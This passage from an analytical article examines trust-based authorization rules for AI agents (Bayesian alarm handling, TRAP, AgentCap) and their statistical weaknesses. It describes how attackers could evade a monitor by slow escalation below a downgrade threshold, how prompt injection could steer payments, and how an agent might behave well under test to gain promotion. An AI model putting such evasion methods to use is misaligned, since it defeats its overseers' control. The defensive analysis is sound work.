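An alarm multiplies the odds that the agent is unsound by 0.20 ÷ 0.01, or 20, and a clean reading multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81. About 14 clean readings undo one alarm, because 0.81¹⁴ is roughly 1/20. If the shop initially saw a 2% chance that its agent was unsound, one alarm raises it to 29%, and 14 clean readings bring it back to about 2%. A rule that downgrades after one alarm and restores the level after 14 clean readings therefore weights each kind of reading correctly.

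The result changes quickly as the monitor gets noisier. The unsound agent still triggers an alarm on 20% of readings in every row below:

| False-alarm rate | One alarm multiplies the odds by | Chance of unsoundness after one alarm, starting from 2% | Clean readings that undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 29% | about 14 |
| 5% | 4 | 7.5% | about 8 |
| 10% | 2 | 3.9% | about 6 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, an alarm is weak evidence, and a rule designed for the better monitor would downgrade sound agents far too often. Suppose each alarm downgrades the agent for the next 14 readings. A sound agent would spend about 12% of its time downgraded with the 1% monitor, but about 58% with the 10% monitor, even if the shop ignored every alarm that arrived during a downgrade. The response to a noisier signal should therefore be milder, such as waiting for a second alarm or having a person check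 the next few refunds.

This explains some of the differences between the designs. Bara can justify reacting to a single critical error if sound agents almost never make one, but he waits for two bad cycles before reacting to ordinary errors because they are more common. Weber and Taneja wait for a high rate of corrections for a similar reason. An alert from a phrase detector that customers can trigger at will should lead to the mildest response, unless someone confirms that the agent obeyed the phrase.

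The calculation assumes that readings are independent, but alarms often aren't. If the agent misunderstands one rule about broken lamps, three refunds may set off three alarms for the same reason, and multiplying by 20 each time would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays sound or stays unsound, but an agent that has just read a malicious message may have become unsound since its last clean reading.

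The shop also has to know the two alarm rates, and none of these designs comes with measured values. AWS's system can gather relevant evidence by inserting artificial cases with known right answers into a small share of the agent's work. If the shop planted both harmless and harmful cases, it could estimate false alarms and missed failures separately.

### When the risk outweighs the benefit

A 29% chance that the agent is unsound doesn't by itself tell the shop what to do. The shop also needs to know what it gains from letting the agent act and what it loses when the agent does harm. Let p be the chance that the next action is harmful. Letting the agent act is worthwhile while

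(1 − p) × benefit > p × loss, which means p < benefit ÷ (benefit + loss)

Suppose each correct refund the agent pays alone saves $2 of staff time, and a wrong one costs the shop about $40 at level 3 and $300 at level 4. The highest acceptable chance of harm is then 2 ÷ 42, or 4.8%, at level 3, and 2 ÷ 302, or 0.66%, at level 4.

Suppose that an unsound agent pays one refund in ten wrongly and a sound one almost never does. At the initial 2% suspicion, the chance of harm per refund is 0.2%, so the agent can work at level 4. An alarm from the 1% monitor raises the chance of harm to 2.9%, which is too high for level 4 but acceptable for level 3, so the shop should downgrade the agent by one level and need not send it back to reading orders. An alarm from the 10% monitor raises the chance to only 0.39%, so the agent should stay at level 4.

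The same calculation shows when to restore the higher level. After nine clean readings, the chance of harm falls to 0.57%, below the limit for level 4, though the agent is still more suspect than before the alarm. A shop that loses more from each wrong refund should wait longer.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) tested two trading policies on the same evidence. After the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had proved itself, the cautious policy cut the agent's maximum order to $1,000 and ended live trading. The more tolerant policy set a maximum of $5,000 and let live trading continue. Shajari wrote both policies by hand, so the test shows only that the software applied them. Either policy could be reasonable, depending on how much loss the owner is willing to accept.

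The formula allows almost no autonomy when potential losses are very large. If a mistake would cost $100,000 and each correct action saves $2, the chance of harm has to stay below 0.002%. Similarly, where an error could cause serious legal, financial or safety harm, Bara's framework keeps even an agent with a mature record at or below the second level, at which a person reviews everything. To justify more autonomy under the formula, an organisation would have to show that the agent fails less than once in 50,000 actions, which takes far more evidence than most can collect.

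### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate f and the shop checks n independent refunds. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. For a failure rate to be ruled out at 95% confidence, that chance must be below 5%. The highest rate that survives the test is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

The shop needs 299 clean refunds to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. Fifty clean actions, the length of AWS's window, give a bound of 5.8%. The bound is 31% after eight clean trials and 63% after three. For the $100,000 mistake, the shop would need about 150,000 clean actions.

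A cycle in Bara's framework contains many outputs, so eight cycles can provide more evidence than eight refunds. If each cycle is a single trial, eight without a critical error are still consistent with critical errors in almost a third of cycles. Counting outputs is more informative, but only if someone checks them. At the third level, Bara suggests initially checking a 20% sample. With 50 outputs per cycle, the team would check 80 in eight cycles, and finding no critical error would give an upper bound of 3.7% on the share of outputs with critical errors. The 320 unsampled outputs add no evidence unless automated checks can detect the same errors.

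Nine clean readings were enough to restore the agent to level 4, although under the 3/n bound it would take about 450 clean refunds to prove that the chance of harm was within the 0.66% acceptable at that level. Nine were enough because the shop already believed its agent was 98% likely to be sound, while the 3/n bound uses no prior belief about the agent. A new agent has yet to justify that belief, so a first upgrade should take much longer than recovery from a single alarm. Weber and Taneja apply the same formula to both, which is simple but discards useful evidence about an agent with a long record.

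The 95% confidence also depends on deciding n in advance and looking at the result once. A system that checks the record repeatedly and upgrades the agent the first time it passes gives an unsound agent many chances. The unsound agent with a 20% alarm rate has a 17% chance of completing eight readings without an alarm. If the shop tests it in batches of eight, it has an 84% chance of passing at least once in ten batches. Weber and Taneja use separate windows for upgrades so that no output is counted twice, but each new window still gives the agent another chance to pass.

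Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for repeated checks by carrying the whole record forward. With the first monitor, the shop starts with an evidence ratio of 1, multiplies it by about 1.24 for each clean reading, divides it by 20 for each alarm, and upgrades the agent when the ratio reaches 20. An agent that triggers no alarms reaches 20 after 15 readings, and each alarm adds about 14 more. An unsound agent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the shop checks. This limit holds only if the shop has the alarm rates right and the readings are independent.

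### When a record stops applying

A long, accurate track record may no longer describe the current agent, because the operator may have replaced the model, rewritten the instructions or added a tool while keeping the agent's name and credentials. Shajari therefore distinguishes valid evidence, which is authentic and up to date, from applicable evidence, which describes the system and conditions at hand. A test of last month's version can still be valid but provide little evidence about this month's, so it no longer supports the authority that the agent holds.

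Shajari tested this idea with scripted scenarios for a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In one, the market entered conditions that earlier tests hadn't covered. The software cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000, ended live trading and required human approval. When the market returned to familiar conditions, the old evidence applied again and the agent regained its authority without building a new record. A slow recovery would have served no purpose, because nothing had suggested that the agent itself was unsound. In another scenario, a change of model also reduced the agent's authority, while a change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The scripts told the software what had changed, so these tests don't show that it would notice the changes on its own. None of the tests promoted an agent step by step.

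Discarding the whole record after every change would be safe, but an agent that had to start again each time might never reach the top level. Reaching Bara's top level takes at least 32 weeks, and an organisation may well change its model several times in that period. Shajari allows a deployment to keep the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies and suspend the rest. After the shop adds a gift-voucher tool, for example, the agent might keep its refund level while staff check its vouchers.

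In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), the grant lists the kinds of change to the agent it can survive and sets a ceiling that no later evidence can raise, both fixed when the user issues it. If the agent changes in a way that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. AWS tests a new version of an agent against prepared cases whenever someone changes its prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the release after a single unauthorized tool call in an adversarial case. AWS doesn't say whether the trust score resets after a successful release. If it carries over, most of the first 50-action window will cover the previous version's actions.

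A new task raises the same problem as a new model. Weber and Taneja separate skills, so good refund work doesn't earn the agent authority over complaints. Shajari adds a check for changes that narrow some permissions and widen others. If a change allows even one request that the old permissions would have blocked, it counts as an upgrade in that respect and has to pass the upgrade policy. So the shop couldn't avoid the policy by lowering the refund limit from $50 to $20 while giving the agent the voucher tool.

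A record earned in a test environment is also weaker evidence of how an agent will do in real work. A trading agent that does well with pretend money has shown that it can choose trades and obey limits, but not how it copes when its own orders move the price, a broker fills only half an order or a service fails. Shajari recommends following success in a test environment with small, closely monitored and preferably reversible actions. He also warns that an agent able to tell tests from real operation may behave differently in each, so a clean test record could belong to an agent that behaves well in order to be promoted.

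The agent must not control the record either. Under Shajari's design, it may ask for more authority but can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and that evidence should come from protected logs, hidden tests or human reviewers. A rule with a waiting period or separate thresholds for promotion and demotion also needs a history of the agent's previous levels and when it moved between them. Shajari requires the system to keep this history in protected storage and not take it from the agent. Otherwise an injected message could lead the shop's agent to delete yesterday's alarm, and the rule would restore its $500 limit without the clean readings required after an alarm.

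## A rule that drops at once and climbs after three good readings: TRAP

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), a rule that raises and lowers an agent's permissions using very little history. TRAP stores only the agent's authority level, its last score and a count of recent good readings. One sharp fall in the score can downgrade the agent at once, while an upgrade takes three good readings in a row.

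Shihab and colleagues used a simulator to generate every score. They ran no language-model agent, and the levels carried no actual permissions. The results therefore describe how the rule responds to certain series of numbers. The paper gives the algorithm in full, so readers can work out why the rule responds as it does, including in cases the paper doesn't cover.

### From three numbers to six levels

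At each decision interval, TRAP receives three numbers between 0 and 1, for the agent's trust, its stability and the risk of its surroundings. It combines them into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

TRAP takes the three numbers as given. Some rules instead compute trust from outcomes. For example, *AgentCap* (2026) lowers an agent's score after each denied call. TRAP also leaves the length of an interval open, so it could be one tool call or ten minutes.

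Five band edges, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the readiness scale into authority levels 0 to 5. A score's level is the number of edges it has reached, so 0.55 is level 3. (These levels are separate from the shop's four.) Shihab and colleagues took the weights and edges from an earlier study and didn't calibrate them against any real system.

Some consequences of these numbers look unintended. An agent with no trust, perfect stability and no risk scores 0.30, which is enough for level 1. No agent can earn the top level, because an upgrade to level 5 requires 0.85 and the highest possible score is 0.80.

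### Downgrade, upgrade or hold

After computing the new score, TRAP goes through three cases in order:

1. **Restrict.** If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent moves to the level that the new score maps to, unless it is already at or below that level. The count of good readings returns to zero.
2. **Escalate.** Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the agent's current level, the count rises by one. When it reaches three, the agent moves up one level and the count returns to zero.
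3. **Hold.** Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

Suppose an agent starts with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.80 and risk of 0.20. Its readiness is 0.35 + 0.24 − 0.04, or 0.55, which puts it at level 3. It then reads a malicious message, and the three numbers change to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. Readiness falls to 0.24. The table follows the agent from there, with invented readings:

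| Interval | Readiness | What TRAP does | Count | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | Sets the starting level | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.24 | Downgrades after a fall of 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.37 | Holds, because an upgrade needs 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | Counts a good reading | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Counts a good reading | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.39 | Holds and clears the count | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.43 | Counts a good reading | 1 | 1 |
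| 7 | 0.45 | Counts a good reading | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.46 | Upgrades by one level | 0 | 2 |

The agent lost two levels in one interval and took seven more intervals to regain one. Its reading at interval 5 was only 0.01 too low, but the two good readings before it no longer counted. To return to level 3, it now needs three consecutive readings of at least 0.55, the score it had when TRAP first placed it there.

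### An abrupt decline

The main experiment used 100 simulated traces, each 100 intervals long. Trust and stability vary slightly for the first 40 intervals. At interval 40, trust drops by 0.20 to 0.40 and stability by 0.10 to 0.25, while risk jumps from 0.15–0.30 to 0.60–0.85. Recovery starts at interval 60, when risk partly subsides and trust and stability begin to climb.

Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP and four alternatives on the same traces. A static policy never changed the starting level. Two versions of TRAP used a single input, either trust or the absence of risk. The symmetric policy used the full readiness score but needed three consecutive readings before raising or lowering an agent's level. For a downgrade, all three had to be more than 0.05 below the level's lower edge.

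| Policy | Intervals from decline to first downgrade | Intervals from start of recovery to first upgrade | Share of upgrades after recovery began that came with trust below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 0.00 | 15.13 | 0.505 |
| Risk only | 0.00 | 2.28 | 0.795 |
| Symmetric | 2.00 | 17.14 | 0.480 |
| TRAP | 0.00 | 10.72 | 0.555 |

TRAP downgraded every agent in the same interval as the decline. The symmetric policy took two intervals longer because it needed three low readings. Over the 20 intervals of degraded operation, agents had excess authority for an average of 0.81 intervals under TRAP and 9.79 under the symmetric policy. The second figure is high partly because the symmetric policy moves agents one level at a time, so a fall from level 3 to level 1 takes six low readings.

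The simulator draws a new risk value at every interval, so the risk signal fluctuates even when nothing has changed. Because the risk-only policy responds to these fluctuations, an average of 24% of its upgrades came during the degraded period, when a cautious rule should have granted none. TRAP and the symmetric policy granted no upgrades during that period.

TRAP also changed levels least often of the four policies that could change them. Its level stayed the same in 96.99% of intervals, compared with 96.46% for the symmetric policy, or about 3.0 changes per trace compared with 3.5. This small difference doesn't necessarily mean that TRAP is less disruptive, because a fall of two levels counts as one change under TRAP but two under the symmetric policy.

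### Why the first upgrade comes sooner

TRAP is designed to upgrade slowly, yet it recovers before the symmetric policy. Both require three consecutive readings with the same margin to upgrade, and they differ only in how they downgrade. TRAP's first upgrade comes sooner mainly because its agents have sometimes fallen further.

If an agent's readiness settles at 0.18 after the decline, TRAP sends it straight to level 0. The symmetric policy lowers it only to level 1, because the next downgrade requires readings below 0.15. With the simulator's average settings, readiness rises by about 0.065 as soon as recovery begins and by about 0.007 per interval after that. The agent under TRAP needs readings of 0.25 to leave level 0, so it reaches level 1 within a few intervals. Under the symmetric policy, the agent takes more than 20 intervals to reach the 0.40 it needs to move up from level 1.

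TRAP's upgrade raises its agent only to the level that the other agent never lost, and from then on the two are in the same position. By the measure in the table, though, TRAP recovers about 20 intervals sooner.

This explanation comes from applying the two algorithms by hand, but the trace-by-trace results fit it. Of the 99 traces on which both policies eventually upgraded the agent, TRAP did so earlier on 34, at the same time on 65 and never later. Its average lead of 6.38 intervals therefore comes entirely from those 34 traces, where the lead must average nearly 19 intervals. If TRAP generally recovered faster, it would have upgraded the agent earlier on more traces.

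The same mechanism probably explains much of a less favorable result for TRAP: 55.5% of its upgrades after recovery began came while trust was below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric policy. Trust averages about 0.375 when recovery begins and gains about 0.01 per interval, so it needs roughly 22 intervals to reach 0.60. An early upgrade from level 0 to level 1 almost certainly comes before then, so it raises TRAP's share of low-trust upgrades without giving the agent more authority than it would have had under the symmetric policy.

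TRAP still allows a larger upgrade at low trust, because high stability and low risk can compensate. An agent with trust of 0.40, stability of 1 and no risk scores 0.50 and can climb from level 1 to level 2. A separate minimum for trust, like the one AWS sets for safety, would prevent this. Shihab and colleagues did not test such a minimum, and they note that they chose the 0.60 line for the evaluation without evidence that it marks a real boundary of trustworthiness.

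### What changing the settings does

The authors then varied one setting at a time and measured how long TRAP took to make its first upgrade after recovery began:

| Setting | Values tried | Average intervals to first upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above the band edge | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 9.18, 10.72, 12.57 |
| Consecutive readings required | 2, 3, 4 | 9.48, 10.72, 11.74 |
| Fall that triggers a downgrade | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 10.72, 10.72, 10.72 |

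A wider margin or a longer required run delays the upgrade. On matched traces, each extra required reading adds slightly more than one interval to the delay, presumably because the agent has one more chance to break its run.

Changing the weights produced no such pattern. Moving 0.1 of weight from trust to stability raised the average wait from 10.72 to 12.58 intervals, but moving 0.1 the other way also raised it, to 11.35. New weights change every score but not the band edges, so an organisation that adjusts the weights without moving the band edges may not know whether it has made the rule stricter.

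The downgrade threshold had no effect on recovery, and TRAP downgraded the agent immediately at all three values. These results give little guidance on where to set the threshold, because even the mildest decline in the simulator lowers readiness by about 0.19 before accounting for ordinary variation, and every value tested was low enough to detect that. Choosing between 0.05 and 0.15 would require tests with smaller declines and a noisier signal, so that a sensitive threshold could produce false alarms.

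### When readiness declines slowly

TRAP can downgrade an agent only through its first case, which depends on how fast readiness falls, not how low it is. If readiness slips from 0.55 to 0.46, 0.37, 0.28 and 0.19, no single fall exceeds 0.10. The last score maps to level 0, but the agent is still at level 3 and will stay there unless readiness drops sharply.

Shihab and colleagues measured this in a further experiment, which they designed after seeing the earlier results. They kept the same traces but spread the decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The total fall in readiness stayed at about 0.3. The table gives the average number of intervals, out of 20, that agents spent with excess authority:

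| Length of decline | Static | Symmetric | TRAP | Traces on which TRAP downgraded the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 19.85 | 9.79 | 0.81 | 100 |
| 5 intervals | 19.05 | 10.12 | 18.92 | 4 |
| 10 intervals | 17.89 | 10.28 | 18.15 | 0 |
| 20 intervals | 15.41 | 9.85 | 15.89 | 0 |

When the decline lasted ten intervals or more, TRAP did slightly worse than a policy that never changes permissions. On five traces, it had upgraded the agent before the decline began and then left it at the higher level. When the decline lasted five intervals, TRAP's four downgrades came on traces that happened to contain a single fall of more than 0.10.

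The authors predicted that longer declines would produce more excess authority, but the table shows the opposite. A slower decline takes longer to bring readiness below the agent's level, so fewer of the window's 20 intervals count. The experiment also raises readiness again from interval 60. If readiness had stayed low, TRAP would have left the excess authority in place indefinitely.

Taking readings more often can make TRAP less protective. Suppose readiness falls by 0.30 in one minute. A system that checks every minute records one fall of 0.30 and downgrades the agent, but a system that checks every ten seconds may record six falls of 0.05 and do nothing.

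Averaging has a similar effect. If TRAP's trust input were a plain average over the last 50 actions, the length of AWS's window, one disastrous action could lower trust by at most 0.02 and readiness by at most 0.01. An agent that suddenly began failing at everything would appear to be declining gradually.

### How an attacker could use the gap

An attacker who knows the threshold can avoid a downgrade by keeping each fall in readiness at or below 0.10. If stability and risk don't change, trust can fall by as much as 0.20 per interval. At the shop, a swindler might begin with an ordinary complaint, add a false detail in the next message and ask for an exception in the one after that, so that each message looks only slightly worse than the last. The attacker doesn't need access to the monitor, but without it he would have to guess how much each message lowers the score.

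*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes this kind of threat in long-running agents, where the drift is visible from outside but no explicit safety rule blocks it. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark that leads agents built on real models towards harmful work over several turns, found slow escalation to be the most uniformly effective pattern. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom failed when the harmful request came early or the pressure rose fast, but were more vulnerable to a slow build-up and to a sudden change of direction. The benchmark measured the agents' actions and gave them no readiness scores, so it doesn't show how quickly a monitor's estimate of trust would have fallen.

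### A second trigger

Shihab and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding a second trigger that depends on the level of readiness, so that a slow fall eventually causes a downgrade and a sharp one still causes it immediately. One version would borrow the symmetric policy's test and downgrade the agent after three consecutive readings more than 0.05 below the lower edge of its level. In the slide from 0.55 to 0.19, the readings of 0.37, 0.28 and 0.19 are all below the limit of 0.45 for level 3. The agent would lose its level on the third reading, and could go straight to level 0 if the trigger used TRAP's mapping.

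Factories have long faced a similar problem in detecting when a machine is going out of adjustment. One tool is the Shewhart chart, which compares each measurement with fixed limits. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that it catches large shifts quickly, but uses other charts for small ones. TRAP's existing trigger is worse than a Shewhart chart at detecting slow decline, because it compares each reading with the one before. A slow decline would eventually cross a fixed limit, but TRAP's point of comparison falls along with the readings.

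Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, explains that the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is used mainly to detect gradual shifts. It adds up how far readings fall below a target, after subtracting a small allowance from each shortfall, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With a target of 0.55 and an allowance of 0.03, a reading of 0.46 adds 0.06 and the next, of 0.37, adds 0.15. The total of 0.21 would pass a limit of 0.20 at the second reading.

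CUSUM's drawback is false alarms. In experiments with monitors that track how well an agent's internal model predicts its surroundings, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that CUSUM had a false-alarm rate above 95% even without drift. CUSUM assumes that the statistical properties of ordinary noise stay constant, but those of the prediction errors changed over time. A trust estimate could easily have the same problem, for instance if the shop's agent gets harder complaints every December. A test based on band edges is less prone to false alarms because movement within a band doesn't trigger it, but ordinary variation could still do so when an agent is near the bottom of its band.

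### Identical agents at different levels

An agent's level under TRAP depends on how it reached its present condition, a property called path dependence. Shihab and colleagues restate results from an earlier study in which they built histories that ended at the same trust, stability and risk. In one case these were 0.68, 0.76 and 0.16, giving a readiness of 0.536, and agents that arrived there at level 0 or level 3 stayed at that level. They tested 50 such conditions, with readiness between 0.484 and 0.548, and found the same three-level gap in every one.

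The authors constructed these histories to expose the gap, so they don't show how often it arises. In 4,000 ordinary simulated traces per setting, 46% to 69% of recurring conditions appeared at two or more levels, depending on how finely the authors divided the scale. They caution that this is partly because levels persist within a single trace.

Part of the three-level gap is also temporary. If readiness stays at 0.536, the agent at level 0 moves to level 1 after three good readings and to level 2 after three more. It stops there because the next upgrade needs 0.55, so the lasting gap between the two agents is one level. The lasting gap would be two levels if the second agent had been at level 4 when its score fell to 0.536, because TRAP would let it stay at that level.

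Some path dependence is desirable, because an agent that set off an alarm an hour ago is more suspect than one with the same score and a clean record. The gap between AWS's upgrade and downgrade thresholds also makes an agent's level depend on its history, but the agent still loses its level when its score reaches that level's floor. TRAP has no floor, and its memory can favour the wrong agent. If two agents both score 0.536, the one in slow decline may hold level 4 while the one that has been improving remains at level 2.

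An agent's level is therefore a poor guide to its current readiness. A manager who sees "level 3" on a dashboard can't tell whether the agent's readiness is 0.60 or 0.10 without also looking up the score.

### What noise would do

As with a single alarm, an immediate downgrade after one sharp fall makes sense only if sound agents hardly ever have such a fall, which is true in the simulator. The calculations below use the simulator's published settings but are not from the paper.

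In the stable phase, the change in readiness from one interval to the next has a standard deviation of about 0.015, most of it from risk. A fall of 0.10 is nearly seven standard deviations, so a false alarm is practically impossible. The experiments therefore tested TRAP on a signal with almost none of the errors that put asymmetric rules at a disadvantage.

If the standard deviation were 0.05 instead and the changes followed a normal distribution, a fall of more than 0.10, or two standard deviations, would occur in about 2.3% of intervals. The downgrade trigger would then go off falsely about once every 44 intervals. If an interval is one refund, that could be several times a day.

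How much each false alarm costs depends on the wait for three consecutive good readings. Let p be the chance that any one reading is good, and suppose the readings are independent. To complete a run of three, the agent must first complete a run of two and then get one more good reading. If that reading is bad, it starts again from nothing. So

wait for three = (wait for two + 1) ÷ p

Applying the same step to shorter runs gives the formula in Cut the Knot's *Waiting for Multiple Heads*, a page on coin-tossing problems:

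average wait for three in a row = 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

For a run of any length k, Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, gives the average as (1 − pᵏ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pᵏ). The waits grow quickly as readings become less reliable:

| Chance that a reading is good | Two in a row | Three in a row | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 intervals | 3.7 | 5.2 |
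| 70% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 14 | 30 |

Requiring a fourth consecutive good reading delays the increase in an agent's permissions by an interval and a half if each reading has a 90% chance of being good, and by 16 intervals if the chance is 50%. The parameter sweep found that an extra reading added only about 1.2 intervals, but the simulator's signal was clean. The delay would be much longer in a noisy system.

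These waits are for climbing one level. A single false reading of 0.24 would drop an agent from level 3 to level 1, as in the worked example, and the agent would then need two runs of three good readings to return to level 3.

Noise hurts some sound agents far more than others. Suppose an agent's true readiness is steady at 0.52, near the bottom of the band for level 3, and its readings scatter around that value enough to produce the 0.05 standard deviation. Nearly every false alarm leaves it with a reading below 0.50 and lowers it one level. It needs three readings in a row of at least 0.55 to regain the level, and only about 20% of its readings are that high. The average wait is 5 + 25 + 125, or 155 intervals. The agent would spend roughly three-quarters of its time below the level that its true readiness supports. An agent at 0.62 would usually stay within the band after a false alarm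 and keep its level.

Waiting for a second consecutive bad reading before lowering permissions would reduce false alarms. If a sound agent has a 1-in-44 chance of a bad reading in each interval, and bad readings are independent, two in a row occur on average once every 44 + 44², or 1,980, intervals, so the rule would raise about one forty-fifth as many false alarms. It would also respond to a real decline one interval later. In practice, the reduction in false alarms would be smaller because bad readings tend to cluster.

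An attacker could block upgrades without triggering a downgrade. Because one poor reading clears the count, someone who can spoil every third reading can keep a sound agent at its current level indefinitely. At the shop, a few customers sending strange messages might be enough. Subtracting one from the count after a poor reading, instead of clearing it, would let the agent climb despite them, but it would also make upgrades easier for an agent that fails every third time.

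## A trust score that cuts off tools: AgentCap

In TRAP's tests, the authority levels carried no permissions. *AgentCap*, a November 2026 paper by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao of Virginia Tech, ties a trust score to real tool calls. Their system, also called AgentCap, requires a capability token for every call, and an agent whose score is too low can't get one. They tested the system with two commercial language models on standard benchmarks, but almost none of the results concern the trust score.

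### From a proposed call to a signed token

AgentCap puts a policy engine and a gateway between the agent and its tools. When the shop's agent proposes a refund, it also declares an intent, picked from a short list such as "refund an order". The policy engine then checks seven conditions:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which here means cutting it off from all tools.
2. The requested permission is in the policy's catalogue.
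3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support in a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this permission.
5. The agent's trust score meets the permission's threshold.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any permissions that this one depends on.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading sensitive data and sending messages outside the company.

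If every condition holds, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent, and sets an expiry time and a call limit. The agent presents the token with its call. The gateway verifies the signature, checks that the token hasn't expired, been revoked or reached its call limit, and compares the agent, action and resource with those in the token. It forwards the call only if all these checks pass. In the paper's timings, issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80.

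SecurityWeek's account of NIST's zero-trust guidance distinguishes access systems that require certain criteria to be met from those that add up a weighted score. AgentCap mostly uses required criteria. Its trust score is one of seven conditions, and a high score can't make up for failing another condition.

Like AgentCap, other designs use signed tokens because a model can write any request but can't forge a signature. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which has no trust score, a token's holder can add restrictions but never remove them. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the token also stores a fingerprint of the data behind each approval and stops working if the data change. AgentCap's token has no such fingerprint and relies on a short lifetime instead.

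### The money-transfer grant

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao illustrate the policy language with a grant for sending money from a bank account:

| Field | Setting |
|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write to the account's transfers |
| Permitted intents | Pay a bill, or send a payment |
| Trust score | At least 0.8 |
| Prerequisite | A valid token for reading the balance |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds |
| Call budget | 1 |
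| Exclusion group | Financial writes |
| Argument to check for source | Recipient |

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay her electrician $90 and gives his account number. The agent obtains a token to read the balance, then requests one for the transfer with "pay a bill" as its intent. The account number appears in the user's own request, so it passes the source check, and the agent gets 30 seconds to make one payment. If the agent instead took an account number from a malicious note in the transaction history, AgentCap would deny the request because that number would appear only in untrusted text, even though the declared intent would be valid.

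The grant doesn't check where the amount came from. An altered invoice could therefore raise a payment from $90 to $900, as long as the money still went to the electrician. A policy author could add the amount to the checked arguments, but the language has no field for a numerical ceiling, so the shop would have to enforce its $50 limit in the refund tool.

The source check can also refuse legitimate payments. If the user writes "pay the invoice in my inbox", the account number may appear only in the email, which the policy treats as untrusted. AgentCap then denies the requested payment, and the denial lowers the agent's trust score.

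### What one false alarm costs

Each agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. After each outcome, AgentCap updates it:

after a normal outcome: new t = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

after an anomaly: new t = 0.7 × t

An anomaly is either a denied call, whichever condition it failed, or a completed call that the surrounding software labels as abnormal. Three anomalies in a row lower the trust score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write permission after the second. After the third, the score is below 0.3, so AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions and sandboxes it.

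The consequences worked out below follow from these two formulas and are not in the paper. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After one false alarm at 0.8, the gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.44, and the agent needs n normal calls such that

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20

The smallest such n is 79, so after one mistaken denial the agent loses the money-transfer permission for 79 normal calls. A long clean record shortens the wait but can't prevent it. Even an agent with a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.7 and needs 41 normal calls to get back to 0.8.

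An agent can lower its score further by retrying during the wait. If it requests a transfer while its score is 0.56, AgentCap denies the request because the score is too low, then counts the denial as another anomaly and lowers the score to 0.392. A second attempt lowers it to 0.274. One false alarm followed by two legitimate retries is therefore enough to sandbox an agent, and language models often retry when a call fails.

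False alarms also hold the score down over the long run. If a fraction q of an honest agent's calls cause false alarms, its average score settles where gains and losses balance:

average t = 0.01(1 − q) ÷ (0.01(1 − q) + 0.3q)

The table adds the share of time that such an agent would qualify for the money-transfer permission. It assumes that false alarms are independent, the agent never requests a transfer while its score is too low, and the agent escapes the sandbox.

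| False-alarm rate | Average score | Time at or above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.89 | about 79% |
| 1% | 0.77 | about 45% |
| 2% | 0.62 | about 14% |
| 5% | 0.39 | under 1% |

The first row uses the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for its auto-mode classifier. At that rate, an honest agent would be unable to send money about a fifth of the time. At 5%, the average is so close to 0.3 that the agent would soon be in the sandbox.

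AgentCap is harsh because it gives one anomaly 30 times the weight of one normal outcome (0.3 against 0.01). *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also describes short-lived grants based on a trust score, which is calculated by Bayesian updating. Its formula for the long-run score has the same form as the one above, but the weight on failures is adjustable. In the paper's example, a failure counts three times as much as a success, and an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75. With AgentCap's weight of 30, the same agent would average 0.23 and be in the sandbox. The paper's results come only from numerical simulations, so neither weight is based on observed agents.

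The right weight for an anomaly depends on how noisy the monitor is, as in the shop's Bayesian calculation. AgentCap instead gives every anomaly the same weight. An attempt to pay a stranger cuts the score by 30%, and so does a request that arrives before the agent has read the balance.

### Leaving the sandbox

A sandboxed agent can't recover through good behaviour. It gets no tokens, so it makes no normal calls, and each request brings another denial, which multiplies its score by 0.7. An agent that entered the sandbox with a score of 0.274 would fall to 0.046 after five more requests.

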